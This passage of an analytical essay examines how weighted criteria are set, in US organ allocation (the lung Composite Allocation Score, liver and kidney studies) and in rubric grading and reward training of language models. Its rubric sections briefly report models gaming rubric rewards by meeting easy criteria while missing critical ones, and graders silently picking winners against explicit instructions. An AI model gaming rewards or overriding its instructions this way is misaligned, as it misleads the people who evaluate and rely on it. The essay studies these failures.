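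People also need some power to act on what they see. Amazon gave its customers a slider for the confidence threshold, with advice on how to set it for different uses. Dobbe and colleagues, drawing on the ACLU's reply to Amazon, observe that some of the thresholds appear arbitrary. Critics could make that complaint because the numbers were public, but the people in the photographs still had no say in which threshold a police force would use.

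## Weights taken from people: who gets a transplant

A donated liver or lung has to reach someone within hours, so the people who run a transplant system can't put off a hard choice the way a firm can by interviewing Ana and Ben again. They must decide in advance how much weight to give urgency relative to distance, or a child's claim relative to an adult's. They have looked for the right weights by simulating the effects of different rules and by asking people what matters to them.

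### Trade-off curves for livers

Sharing livers across a country gives the sickest patients a chance wherever they live, but the livers spend longer in transit, which costs money and can damage them. The second main case in Wang's paper is a 2020 study of this problem by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues. They took seven schemes for distributing livers, varied the settings of each, and simulated hundreds of the resulting policies using American registry data. One policy ranks every patient in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital.

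For each policy, they recorded the number of deaths, how much access differed between regions, how far the livers travelled, and how sick the recipients were. They then plotted curves showing which policies are Pareto-optimal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one policy on such a curve leads to 1,500 deaths a year and a gap of 20 points between regions, while its neighbour leads to 1,510 deaths and a gap of 14. Moving from the first policy to the second narrows the gap by six points but adds ten deaths a year. The curve can't settle whether that trade is worth making, and the researchers left the choice to policymakers.

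This presents the problem well, because most people can judge deaths and regional gaps more easily than a points-per-mile penalty. But once policymakers pick a point on the curve, a fixed rule ranks every patient for every liver, including pairs that a doctor who read both files would find hard to rank.

### How the American lung score got its weights

Since March 2023, a weighted sum has ranked patients waiting for lungs in the United States. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, calls it the Composite Allocation Score. According to an OPTN briefing paper (2021), lungs were the first organ to move to this method, which replaces hard boundaries between groups of patients with a single score for each patient.

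The criteria serve different values. Slides prepared by the lung committee's vice-chair for the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2024) classify years of survival gained as utility and medical urgency as justice. The score also gives points to people who have donated an organ, which looks more like gratitude than utility or justice.

OPTN consulted people before it fixed the weights. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (Alcorn, 2020) asked for public comments between August and October 2020. During the same period, members of the transplant community took part in an exercise based on Thomas Saaty's *analytic hierarchy process* (report, OPTN, 2020). In this method, people compare two criteria at a time, and a calculation turns their answers into weights. The lung committee studied the results, then met to discuss "exchange rates" and pairwise comparisons before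 its members retook the exercise (minutes, OPTN, 2020).

The table compares the committee's own result, from slides by OPTN (2021), with the weights that came into force.

| Criterion | Committee's exercise | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival on the waiting list) | 29% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after the transplant | 13% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 17% | 15% | 14.2% |
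| Under 18 | 31% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Past organ donor | 4% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Ease of getting the lungs there | 6% | 10% | 15% |

In the exercise, urgency counted for more than twice as much as survival after the transplant, but OPTN eventually gave them equal weight. The committee had asked for simulations of several sets of weights, including one that made these two equal and one that put 40 per cent on ease of placement. Valapour and colleagues explain that preference exercises settled the 15 per cent weight for biology, whereas the committee wanted more analysis of how the weights on urgency, survival and placement would affect patients.

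So the weights came only partly from what people said mattered. That seems reasonable, since someone who assigns 29 per cent to urgency can't know who would live or die as a result until she sees a simulation. But it's then harder to say whose values the final weights reflect.

### One patient's score

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives enough of the formulas to score an invented patient. Under the 2023 weights, the points for urgency and for survival are

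urgency = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

survival = 25 × e / 1826

Here d is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and e is the number she can expect to live in the five years after one. Statistical models estimate both from facts such as her age, her diagnosis and how far she can walk in six minutes.

Gina is an adult with blood type O who has never donated an organ. The models predict that she would live for half of the next year without a transplant, which gives her 4.2 points for urgency, and for four of the five years after one, which gives her 20 points. Her blood type adds 5 points. Her antibodies rule out half of all donors, and so does her height, but she gets only 0.9 points for the two together because the curves for these rise slowly at first. The donor's hospital is 1,000 nautical miles from hers, which gives her 7.2 points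 for placement. Her total is 37.3 out of 100.

Urgency and survival have the same weight here, but Gina's urgency, which was half of the worst possible, earned her only a sixth of the urgency points. She would have earned half of the survival points if her expected survival had been half of the best possible. OPTN chose a steep curve for urgency so that most of the urgency points go to people close to death. Someone who looked only at the weights would misunderstand how the score works for patients like her.

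The formulas also imply exchange rates between very different things. Since 25 points correspond to 1,826 days of survival, each point is worth about 73 days. A past organ donor gets 5 points, the same as a patient gets for an extra year of expected life after the transplant. A patient under 18 gets 20 points, equivalent to four extra years. These rates may be defensible, and they are much easier to argue about when stated in years than as weights of "5 per cent" and "20 per cent".

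### Blood groups, distance and a change of curve

People with blood type O can accept organs only from type O donors, whose organs can go to patients of any type. In September 2023, six months after the score took effect, OPTN corrected how it treated blood types to improve type O patients' access to transplants. In a May 2026 public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha says that transplant rates for these patients had fallen unexpectedly because the simulations underestimated the effect of ending priority for identical blood types. According to Sinha, the correction raised the points for type O to 5 and improved these patients' transplant rates.

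The committee was planning further help for type O patients when another problem took precedence. In October 2025, the federal agency that oversees OPTN reported a rise, coinciding with the new score, in organs allocated out of sequence, meaning to someone other than the next patient on the ranked list. In November, OPTN's board made an emergency change to shorten journeys and so make the list easier to follow. It raised the weight on placement from 10 to 15 per cent and reduced every other weight in proportion.

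Reducing the other weights in proportion preserves the trade-offs among them, so a past donation still counts as much as a year of life. But the board also replaced the curves that convert distance into points, which mattered more than the change in weight. Suppose Hugo is like Gina except that he has blood type A and his hospital is only 250 nautical miles from the donor's. The donor has type O, so either could accept the lungs.

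| | Gina, 2023 weights | Hugo, 2023 weights | Gina, 2026 weights | Hugo, 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Survival | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Antibodies and height | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Placement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 12.9 |
| Total | 37.3 | 34.0 | 32.2 | 36.9 |

Gina used to rank above Hugo and now ranks below him. If the board had raised the weight to 15 per cent but kept the old curves, she would still be ahead, by 39.2 to 36.9. The extra 750 miles used to lower her score by as much as losing about three and a half months of expected survival after the transplant, and now lower it by as much as losing nearly two years. Someone who knew only that the weight had risen by half would not expect so large a change, which supports the view that a weight means little without its scale.

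Public commenters disliked the change. Several said that the lung committee had unanimously opposed it, and one pointed out that organs allocated out of sequence were already becoming rarer. Two directors of a lung transplant programme in Florida feared that it would harm older patients with scarred lungs. Sinha wanted the old weights back. If that wasn't possible, he would take the five points entirely from children's priority, cutting it from 20 points to 15, and leave the weight for blood type unchanged. A surgeon, a patient and a parent who accepted every figure in the simulations could still disagree about that proposal.

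### What has happened to patients

The trade magazine RT reports a study that found fewer deaths on the waiting list, and fewer removals from it, under the new score. Patients in the top 5 per cent for urgency were about three times less likely to die waiting than under the pre-2017 system. This is encouraging, but a comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes, such as changes in the supply of lungs. Even if the score caused all of the improvement, that would show only that the new weights are better than the old rules. Many other sets of weights might have done as well.

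OPTN's 2025 brief divides the years since 2021 into five periods, the latest starting on 7 May 2026, when the emergency change to the weights took effect. The network plans to compare deaths, transplant rates and distances across these periods, with separate figures for each blood type, and to report to the committee monthly. The change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces it.

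The method may spread to other organs. Weimer describes proposals to allocate kidneys, pancreases and livers by a similar score with the same five goals: saving the sickest patients, improving survival after transplant, helping patients who are hard to match, giving priority to groups such as children and past donors, and placing organs efficiently. As of October 2026, none of these proposals appears to have taken effect.

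### Weights inferred from choices

Researchers can work out weights from people's choices between patients instead of asking them how much each criterion matters. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues did this for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In these exchanges, patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors. The software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the researchers used their weights only to choose among those.

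They first asked 100 people which facts about patients ought to count. The most popular answers were age, which the instructions had mentioned as an example, then healthy behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients, who were either 30 or 70, drank either rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each participant judged all 28 pairs. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient i a score p(i) such that

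P(i chosen over j) = p(i) / [p(i) + p(j)]

The young, healthy patient who rarely drank got a score of 1.00, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission got 0.24. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the first over the second about 81 per cent of the time. Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean saving the first is four times as important. If everyone preferred the first patient even slightly, the ratio of their scores would be enormous.

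In simulations of five years of matching, the software found a donor for about 62 per cent of patients with or without the weights. With the weights, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. The weights mostly affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types, because the others nearly always found a match anyway. When the researchers kept the ranking of the eight profiles but replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 0.993 and 1, the results barely changed.

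That might reassure someone who doubts that exact weights exist, but it depends on the weights having a small role. They were not used to decide whether one patient's life should outweigh two others', and they applied to only eight kinds of patient. The lung score uses weights to trade criteria against each other for every patient, and a change of a few points can reverse a ranking, as it did for Gina and Hugo.

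### People who would rather toss a coin

Freedman and colleagues required every participant to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people are allowed not to choose. They gave 15 kidney dilemmas to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could either pick a patient or "flip a coin".

| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Coin flips |
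|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

If people who would flip a coin chose at random when forced to pick a patient, the 275 flips would split evenly between the patients, and the less popular patients would get about 23 per cent of the votes. If they chose as everyone else does, the figure would be about 11 per cent. In the group that had to choose, it was nearly 17 per cent, and the researchers could reject both assumptions. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, a rough calculation suggests that people who would have flipped a coin picked the more popular patient about seven times in ten.

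Most participants, then, were evidently leaning one way but still wanted the coin to decide. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly chose the patient who drank less, but when they could flip a coin, most did. This can't be a hard case like that of the pie and the sorbet, because the patients differ in only one respect. The participants more likely thought that one drink a week was too trivial a reason to let someone die, or that a coin was fairer.

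This matters for anyone testing the small improvement argument experimentally. If people flip a coin between two patients, and still flip it after one of them improves slightly, the case may be hard, or they may not think that such a small improvement should count. To tell which, the researchers would also have to ask them to compare the improved patient with the original one. If they would flip a coin there too, the test has failed.

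In a second study, 132 people who could choose to flip a coin and 132 who could not each judged 40 random pairs of patients. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models of indecision to the answers of the 106 people who used the coin at least once. For 29 of them, the best fit was a model in which people flip when two patients have similar scores. For 22, it was a model in which people flip when both patients have high scores, and for 30 it was a neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip. A model in which people flip unless one patient is ahead on every criterion was the best fit for nobody.

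The researchers associate the first of these models, indecision between similar scores, with Chang's parity. That seems wrong, since no single score can represent parity. The last model comes closer but, like a Pareto method, allows far too many weights. The researchers don't appear to have tried a model with a limited range of permissible weights, which would be a fairer test.

Indecision is not unique to their survey. *Who Gets the Kidney?* notes that hesitation and disagreement are widespread in studies of this kind, even under controlled conditions.

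### People who change their answers

Most surveys include each question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs recurred across sessions, with the patients and their details in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second, which repeated each of the six pairs twice per session.

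Stability was the share of times someone gave their own more common answer, so the lowest possible figure is 50 per cent. In the second study, stability was above 99 per cent on three easy pairs of patients and between 86 and 88 per cent on three controversial ones. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. The group chose the first patient 53 per cent of the time.

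Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to each of the six pairs, but most were far from choosing at random. Someone who tossed a coin at all 20 showings of a pair would be about 59 per cent stable on average, because one side nearly always comes up more often than the other.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for reasons why people changed their answers. Haste seems unlikely, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair above). The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, because one of the easy pairs differed in just as many respects as the controversial ones. People changed their answers more often when a weighted sum fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. This link is partly a product of the method, though, because the researchers fitted the weights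 to answers that included the repeated pairs, and switching between two patients tends to produce weights that give those patients similar scores.

They also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients:

| Models trained on | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions with the same person | 80% |
| All the answers of two different people | 73% |
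| Two sets of answers from a rule that never changes | 89% |

People agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The last row shows that some of the disagreement comes from the modelling, since even a perfectly consistent rule produced models that gave different answers for one pair in nine.

### The rules behind the answers

Even if someone's answers were stable, a weighted sum might not describe them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would allocate kidneys, using three pairs of patients, two of them from Boerstler and colleagues' study. Participants also saw five descriptions of how someone might decide, and many thought the closest to their own approach was giving each criterion a weight and adding up the results. But these participants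 could say only which criteria mattered more, and couldn't give exact weights.

Their decisions were often more complicated. Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One saw no difference between having one dependant and having two, because losing a parent is terrible for a child either way. Another gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were alike in other respects, so the weight was not fixed.

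One participant looked first at the years of life gained and considered dependants only if the years were close. This sounds sensible, but it can go round in circles. Suppose "close" means within four years, and three patients need a kidney:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 |
| Second | 13 | 1 |
| Third | 16 | 0 |

The first patient beats the second because their years are close and the first has more dependants. The second beats the third for the same reason. But the third beats the first, because a six-year gap is too large to ignore. No set of weights could reproduce these choices, even though the participant would follow the rule every time and might find none of the comparisons hard.

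Four of the 20 participants changed their minds while explaining their reasons, and six expressed doubts about their judgements, some because they wanted more information. Software that averages a participant's old and new opinions would wrongly treat a considered change of mind as random error, and would attribute to her a view she has just rejected. Most participants wanted people to supervise any use of AI in these decisions, although one liked the idea that a computer could do "the cold math" and spare her the guilt.

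### Telling a hard case from noise

We should expect unstable and undecided answers if some patients are on a par, but also if people are tired, careless, short of information, or reluctant to decide who lives. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been indifferent, and that the study provides no causal evidence for any explanation. They add that patients still care who is chosen when the person deciding is indifferent. Weights learned from such answers have the problem that Wang calls unreliability.

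Unstable answers are a bigger problem in *active learning*, where software picks each new question based on earlier answers, often choosing one whose answer it can't yet predict. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the method's success depends on what designers assume about people's preferences and how much their answers vary. Close comparisons reveal the most about someone's exact weights, if she has any. But Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were least stable on these comparisons, so the software may be trying to measure exact weights that people don't have.

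A better experiment would repeat the same pairs in several sessions, both early and late in each. It would include slightly improved versions of both patients, with an improvement that participants agree ought to count, such as an extra year of life. And it would offer separate answers for "equally deserving", "I need to know more" and "I don't want to decide", instead of one coin. The explanations then make different predictions:

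| Why the answers are split | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The patients are tied | Slightly improving one patient settles the choice |
| Random error around a single score | The improved patient beats the other one about as often as she beats her original self |
| Missing information | The missing facts settle the choice |
| Fatigue | Easy pairs also go wrong late in a session |
| Reluctance to decide | People readily say who has the better claim if someone else makes the decision |
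| A hard case | The improved patient nearly always beats her original self but still splits the answers with the other patient, even when people are rested and well informed |

If even a large improvement doesn't settle the choice, the participants may be ignoring the criterion or following a rule like the one about close years.

Someone who passed all these tests would give good evidence that she finds the case hard, but the experiment couldn't refute epistemicism or distinguish parity from incomparability. The researchers might ask her to commit to a policy, such as putting years of life before time waited, and test her again a week later. On Chang's theory, she should now have a reason to choose consistently. But people also like to appear consistent, so she might follow the policy even if it had been chosen by a coin toss.

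## Language models that grade by weighted criteria

The American lung score applies the same criteria and weights to every patient. Developers of language models also use weighted sums to judge written answers, but each question can have its own criteria and weights. A *rubric* lists the criteria and their points. A language model acting as the grader reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. A program then adds up the points.

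### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well language models answer health questions in 5,000 realistic conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) explains that physicians wrote separate criteria for every conversation, each worth between −10 and 10 points. For one conversation, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. For another, an answer loses 8 points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose.

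In this example, someone forgets to take their warfarin one night and asks the next morning what to do. The last criterion below comes from HealthBench, and the others are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to leave out the missed tablet and take the next one at the usual time | 8 | 8 | – |
| Says to tell the clinic that checks her blood | 5 | – | 5 |
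| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent help | 5 | – | 5 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | – | −8 |
| Total | | 10 | 4 |

The program divides an answer's total by the maximum number of positive points available, which here is 20. Answer A scores 50 per cent and answer B scores 20 per cent. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's overall score is the average over all conversations, and only that average has to lie between 0 and 1. A single answer that recommended a double dose and did nothing else would score −40 per cent.

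Answer B earns 12 positive points, so it would beat answer A if the penalty for the double dose were 1 instead of 8. Because points are divided by the total positive points available, an eight-point mistake lowers the score by 40 percentage points in this conversation, but would lower it by only 10 in one with 80 positive points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes that every conversation counts equally in the average, however many criteria it has. The same dangerous advice can therefore lower a model's average four times as much in one conversation as in another, whether or not any physician intended that.

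It is also unclear why physicians chose these numbers. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark built from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent rationale for weighting one element of an answer more heavily than another.

OpenAI checked the grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a criterion, and the physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5 per cent of cases. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and reaches 1 when all of them match. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, who scored 0.681 against each other.

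The grader thus agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. But the check covered only 34 criteria that recur across conversations, and it tested the verdicts on whether each criterion was met, not the points assigned to it. A grader could match the physicians on every criterion even if the penalty for a double dose should be 3 points or 30.

The physicians' disagreement also doesn't show that they found the answers hard to weigh against each other, because nobody asked them to compare them. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

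A single score can also conceal important information, such as how often a system makes inaccurate or harmful claims. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's rubrics to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2 per cent of the available points. Where the rubric anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2 per cent of the summaries made it. Another system could earn the same score while making such claims much more or less often.

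### Rubric scores as rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train models on tasks with no single answer that a program can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the model writes an answer, a grader applies a rubric made for that question, and the score becomes the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well.

A bad weight in a test gives a model the wrong mark, but in training it changes the model that people use. If the rubric above is used in training and the model produces answers A and B, the rubric pushes it towards A. With a penalty of 1 for the double dose, the rubric would push the model towards answers that recommend double doses and add good advice about bleeding.

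*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that very different answers can earn the same reward. An answer C might mention the clinic and the signs of bleeding in technical language but say nothing about the missed tablet. It would earn 10 points, the same as answer A, so training would not favour the answer that tells the patient what to do.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general problem that a response can miss a critical criterion and make up for the lost reward by meeting easier ones. This could be common, since Hisada and colleagues cite a study of 184 weighted criteria in which models failed the criteria with the highest weights most often. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion in a group. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a veto, so a confirmed serious fault cancels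 the credit for everything else, and answer B would get nothing. The NAVSIM driving benchmark treats collisions in much the same way. Someone still has to decide which faults are serious enough to cancel all other credit.

The points may not be the weights that operate in training. Some graders give each criterion a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Suppose a grader gives 0.9 to answers that meet one criterion and 0.1 to those that don't, but only 0.6 and 0.4 on another criterion. If the two have equal weights, meeting the first adds 0.8 to the reward and meeting the second adds 0.2, so the first counts four times as much. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies this problem even in graders that correctly separate good answers from bad ones. This is another case of the problem of scales, with the grader's confidence setting the scale. Adding up points also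 treats the criteria as independent, but *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) observes that they often depend on each other.

### Whether changing the weights changes the result

Many systems avoid choosing weights by giving every criterion the same weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can favour a wrong answer. In its example, one answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Another names the wrong city but scores higher under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

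Their solution resembles the exercise that American transplant officials used. A language model compares two criteria at a time and picks the more important one, or neither. The researchers present each pair in both orders and treat the two criteria as equally important if the answers conflict. A criterion that wins a comparison should get α times the weight of the loser, where the researchers fix α in advance. They report that this beats equal weights on six sets of human preferences.

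But the comparisons can't determine what α should be. In the simplest version of the Paris example, with one criterion for the right city and two for style, the weights are in the ratio α to 1 to 1, and the correct answer wins only if α is above 2. With a third style criterion, α would have to be above 3. The model's judgements about importance are the same in each case, and the researchers set the exchange rate.

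Other studies found that weights hardly mattered. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) compared a grader's verdicts with people's on 2,000 pairs of search results. The two agreed 79.3 per cent of the time with the full rubric and 79.0 per cent with equal weights. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement much more, to 72.8 per cent. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) varied how the scores were combined while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed, and found no consistent improvement from weighting.

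The weights in use may not be very good. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared experts' weights with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average correlation was about 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics that the researchers could score, so criteria the panel rated less necessary tended to earn more points in those rubrics.

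Rankings of whole models are also fairly stable when researchers change the weights:

- *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tried four alternative weightings, and its three agents stayed in the same order.
- *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, tried twelve sets of weights on ten systems. The order barely changed, but one paired comparison, involving the model MiniMax-M3, changes direction almost exactly at the weight the designers had chosen.
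- In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four models came top under every rule the researchers tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights.
- *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reweighted a Korean writing rubric. The gap between students and each of four language models kept its direction, while the order of the models varied.

So large gaps in score survive a change of weights but small ones may not, as anyone who scores with a range of weights would expect. But a stable ranking of models is weak evidence that the grades of individual answers are stable. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and compared the result with a plain translation. The two versions ranked 18 models similarly, with a rank correlation that implies agreement on the order of about 139 of the 153 pairs. Yet the grader's verdicts differed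 on 17.7 per cent of the criteria that physicians or the drafting model had altered, compared with 7.3 per cent when it graded the same thing twice.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) best explains why weights often matter so little. It uses a dataset in which people compared two responses on four criteria and then named an overall winner. In 78 per cent of 30,425 comparisons, one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. No choice of positive weights can change which response scores higher in those comparisons, so a test that averages over all comparisons will make weights look unimportant.

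They then let each criterion have any weight from 0.2 to 0.4 in the remaining comparisons. This settled another 756, about 2.5 per cent of the total. Where people had named a winner, they disagreed with the verdict in 3.9 per cent of these comparisons, against 0.9 per cent where one response was ahead or level on every criterion. In 238 of the 756, trust, ethics and safety was the only criterion favouring the losing response. These included 14 of the 28 disagreements, which suggests that some people would give safety a weight above 0.4. When Pan and colleagues allowed it a weight of up to 0.55, the rule no longer settled any of the 238.

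Inferring a range of weights from a few choices worked less well. In a test on 80 people from another dataset, using up to four comparisons from each, no weights fitted the choices of two people. The ranges for the other 78 settled 110 new comparisons. The person had named a winner in 106 of these, and the ranges got 16 of those wrong.

### Overall verdicts and the sum of the parts

*Rubrics as Rewards* describes a grader that, instead of adding up weighted scores, sees all the criteria with labels for their importance and returns one overall score. This method can account for interactions between criteria that a sum would miss, but nobody can see how the grader traded the criteria off against each other.

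*From Relevance to Utility* reports that the grader's agreement with people fell from 79.3 to 68.7 per cent when it gave a direct score without a rubric. Breaking the judgement into parts evidently helped, although weighting those parts did not.

People's overall verdicts usually fit their own scores on individual criteria. Pan and colleagues examined 2,707 comparisons in which one response scored higher on some criteria and lower on none. The person's overall verdict contradicted their own scores in only 16. When the researchers replaced those scores with the average of three other people's, the number rose to 780. The increase came from disagreement about how helpful, truthful or harmless the responses were, not from different weights, because every comparison had a clear winner under any positive weights.

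### When the rubric names no winner

Pan and colleagues also tested whether graders can identify cases that a rubric leaves undecided. Their TradeoffBench uses simple tasks, such as arithmetic, so that a program can check each response for correctness, completeness, formatting, concision and the presence of a required word. In the strictest version, the grader receives only the winner on each criterion. It may choose a response only if that response wins on at least one criterion and loses on none. It must answer "equal" if the two responses tie on every criterion and "underdetermined" if each wins on at least one. The instructions forbid weights and majority voting.

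Six models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off got every easy case right, but in the 1,345 conflicts they named a winner between 9 and 81 per cent of the time. In 766 of the pairs, one model, GLM-4-9B, picked the same position even after the two responses were swapped. Across the six models, 577 choices went to the same response in both orders. Every one of those responses had won on more criteria, so the choices matched equal weighting, which the instructions had ruled out.

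Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in this version of the test. Three models with reasoning switched on made 2 such errors in 9,720 judgements. Reasoning helped less when the rule was missing. When GPT-6.1-sol read the actual responses with the rule in its instructions, it did not name a winner in any of 400 presentations of a conflict. Without the rule, it named a winner in 176 presentations, and in 119 of those it never mentioned the trade-off it had assumed. Pan and colleagues call this *silent value completion*.

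An "underdetermined" option also fails if the grader doesn't detect the conflict. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol the strict rule and real responses that four people agreed were each better in some respect. The model still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations, because it scored the criteria differently from the people and put one response ahead on every criterion.

### Written principles without numbers

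If weights are hard to justify, a developer might write down principles without them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examine who then sets the priorities. Suppose a user feels tired and can't concentrate, and the principles require the model to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety. One reply says to see a doctor at once because the cause could be diabetes or a brain tumour. Another gently suggests a visit. A third says the user is surely healthy and needs sleep. Any of the three could be judged best, depending on which principles take priority.

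In practice, much of the ranking comes from annotators, the people or models who choose the better of two replies for use in training. Buyl and colleagues call the freedom this gives annotators *discretion* and compare it with a judge's. They had GPT-4o decide which reply each of 21 principles favoured in pairs from two public datasets of human choices. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured a reply or there was what they call consensus, meaning that at least one principle favoured a reply and none opposed it.

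Human annotators went against the consensus in 28.9 per cent of such cases in one dataset and 14.4 per cent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That seems hasty, since an annotator may have had a good reason that was not among the 21 principles, or GPT-4o may have misjudged what a principle favoured. GPT-4o contradicted the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time but, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge, it was agreeing with its own judgements. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) would attribute many of the human cases to annotators misreading or ignoring the principles.

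Even when principles are listed without numerical weights, annotators' choices between them imply weights. Buyl and colleagues estimate these from cases where principles conflict, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that Freedman and colleagues applied to kidney patients. Two principles with equal weights each win half the time, and a principle whose weight is higher by 1 wins about 73 per cent of the time. No principle won every time. In the first dataset, people gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, but the annotators were looking for the less harmful reply.

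Reward models, which learn to score replies from such choices, reproduced this order fairly well. One based on Llama-3 8B ranked about 14 per cent of the pairs of principles differently from people. But the Llama-3 model that the researchers trained with these rewards ranked 71 per cent differently, barely changed from 69 per cent before training. Llama-3 also contradicted the consensus about two thirds of the time, so its rankings may reflect difficulty with the comparisons rather than priorities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from people on roughly 35 per cent of the pairs.

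The way a developer uses the principles can also set priorities. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that, during training, its model drew one principle at random each time it compared two replies. If there are four equally likely principles, three favouring caution and one favouring helpfulness, the model will draw one that favours caution three quarters of the time. The number of principles on a subject then works like a weight, much as overlapping criteria do in a rubric that gives every criterion equal points.

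Principles have an advantage when circumstances vary, because an annotator can decide that a frightened user needs reassurance more than a complete list of diseases. But to recalculate the result under other priorities, as Ben could with the firm's published weights, a critic would first have to do the kind of analysis that Buyl and colleagues did.

### A benchmark for incommensurability

*An incommensurability benchmark?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes testing whether models improve at responding to incommensurable values. It starts from Anthropic's remark that people still have an advantage in research judgement, including choosing which problems matter. That choice may involve values with no common unit, and the post focuses especially on new cases like this. It suggests "a sort of Turing Test". A machine passes a Turing test if people can't tell its answers from a person's.

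Imitation seems a poor standard here, because a model could sound thoughtful without being able to tell a hard case from a tie. A better benchmark would use linked comparisons like those suggested above for kidney patients. For the tired user, it could include slightly and greatly improved versions of both the frank reply and the gentle one. The model's verdicts should stay the same when the order of the replies is swapped.

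TradeoffBench already has some of the necessary parts, such as separate labels for equal and undecided cases, and easy cases that catch a model that never decides. But it counts a case as a conflict when the rule leaves it open, and many of these cases aren't hard. For example, almost anyone would choose a correct response over a shorter one that is wrong. Wang stresses that incommensurability, in his sense, is a relation between options, not objectives. A benchmark therefore needs both easy and hard comparisons that involve the same values, or a model could pass by answering "hard" whenever safety and convenience appear together.

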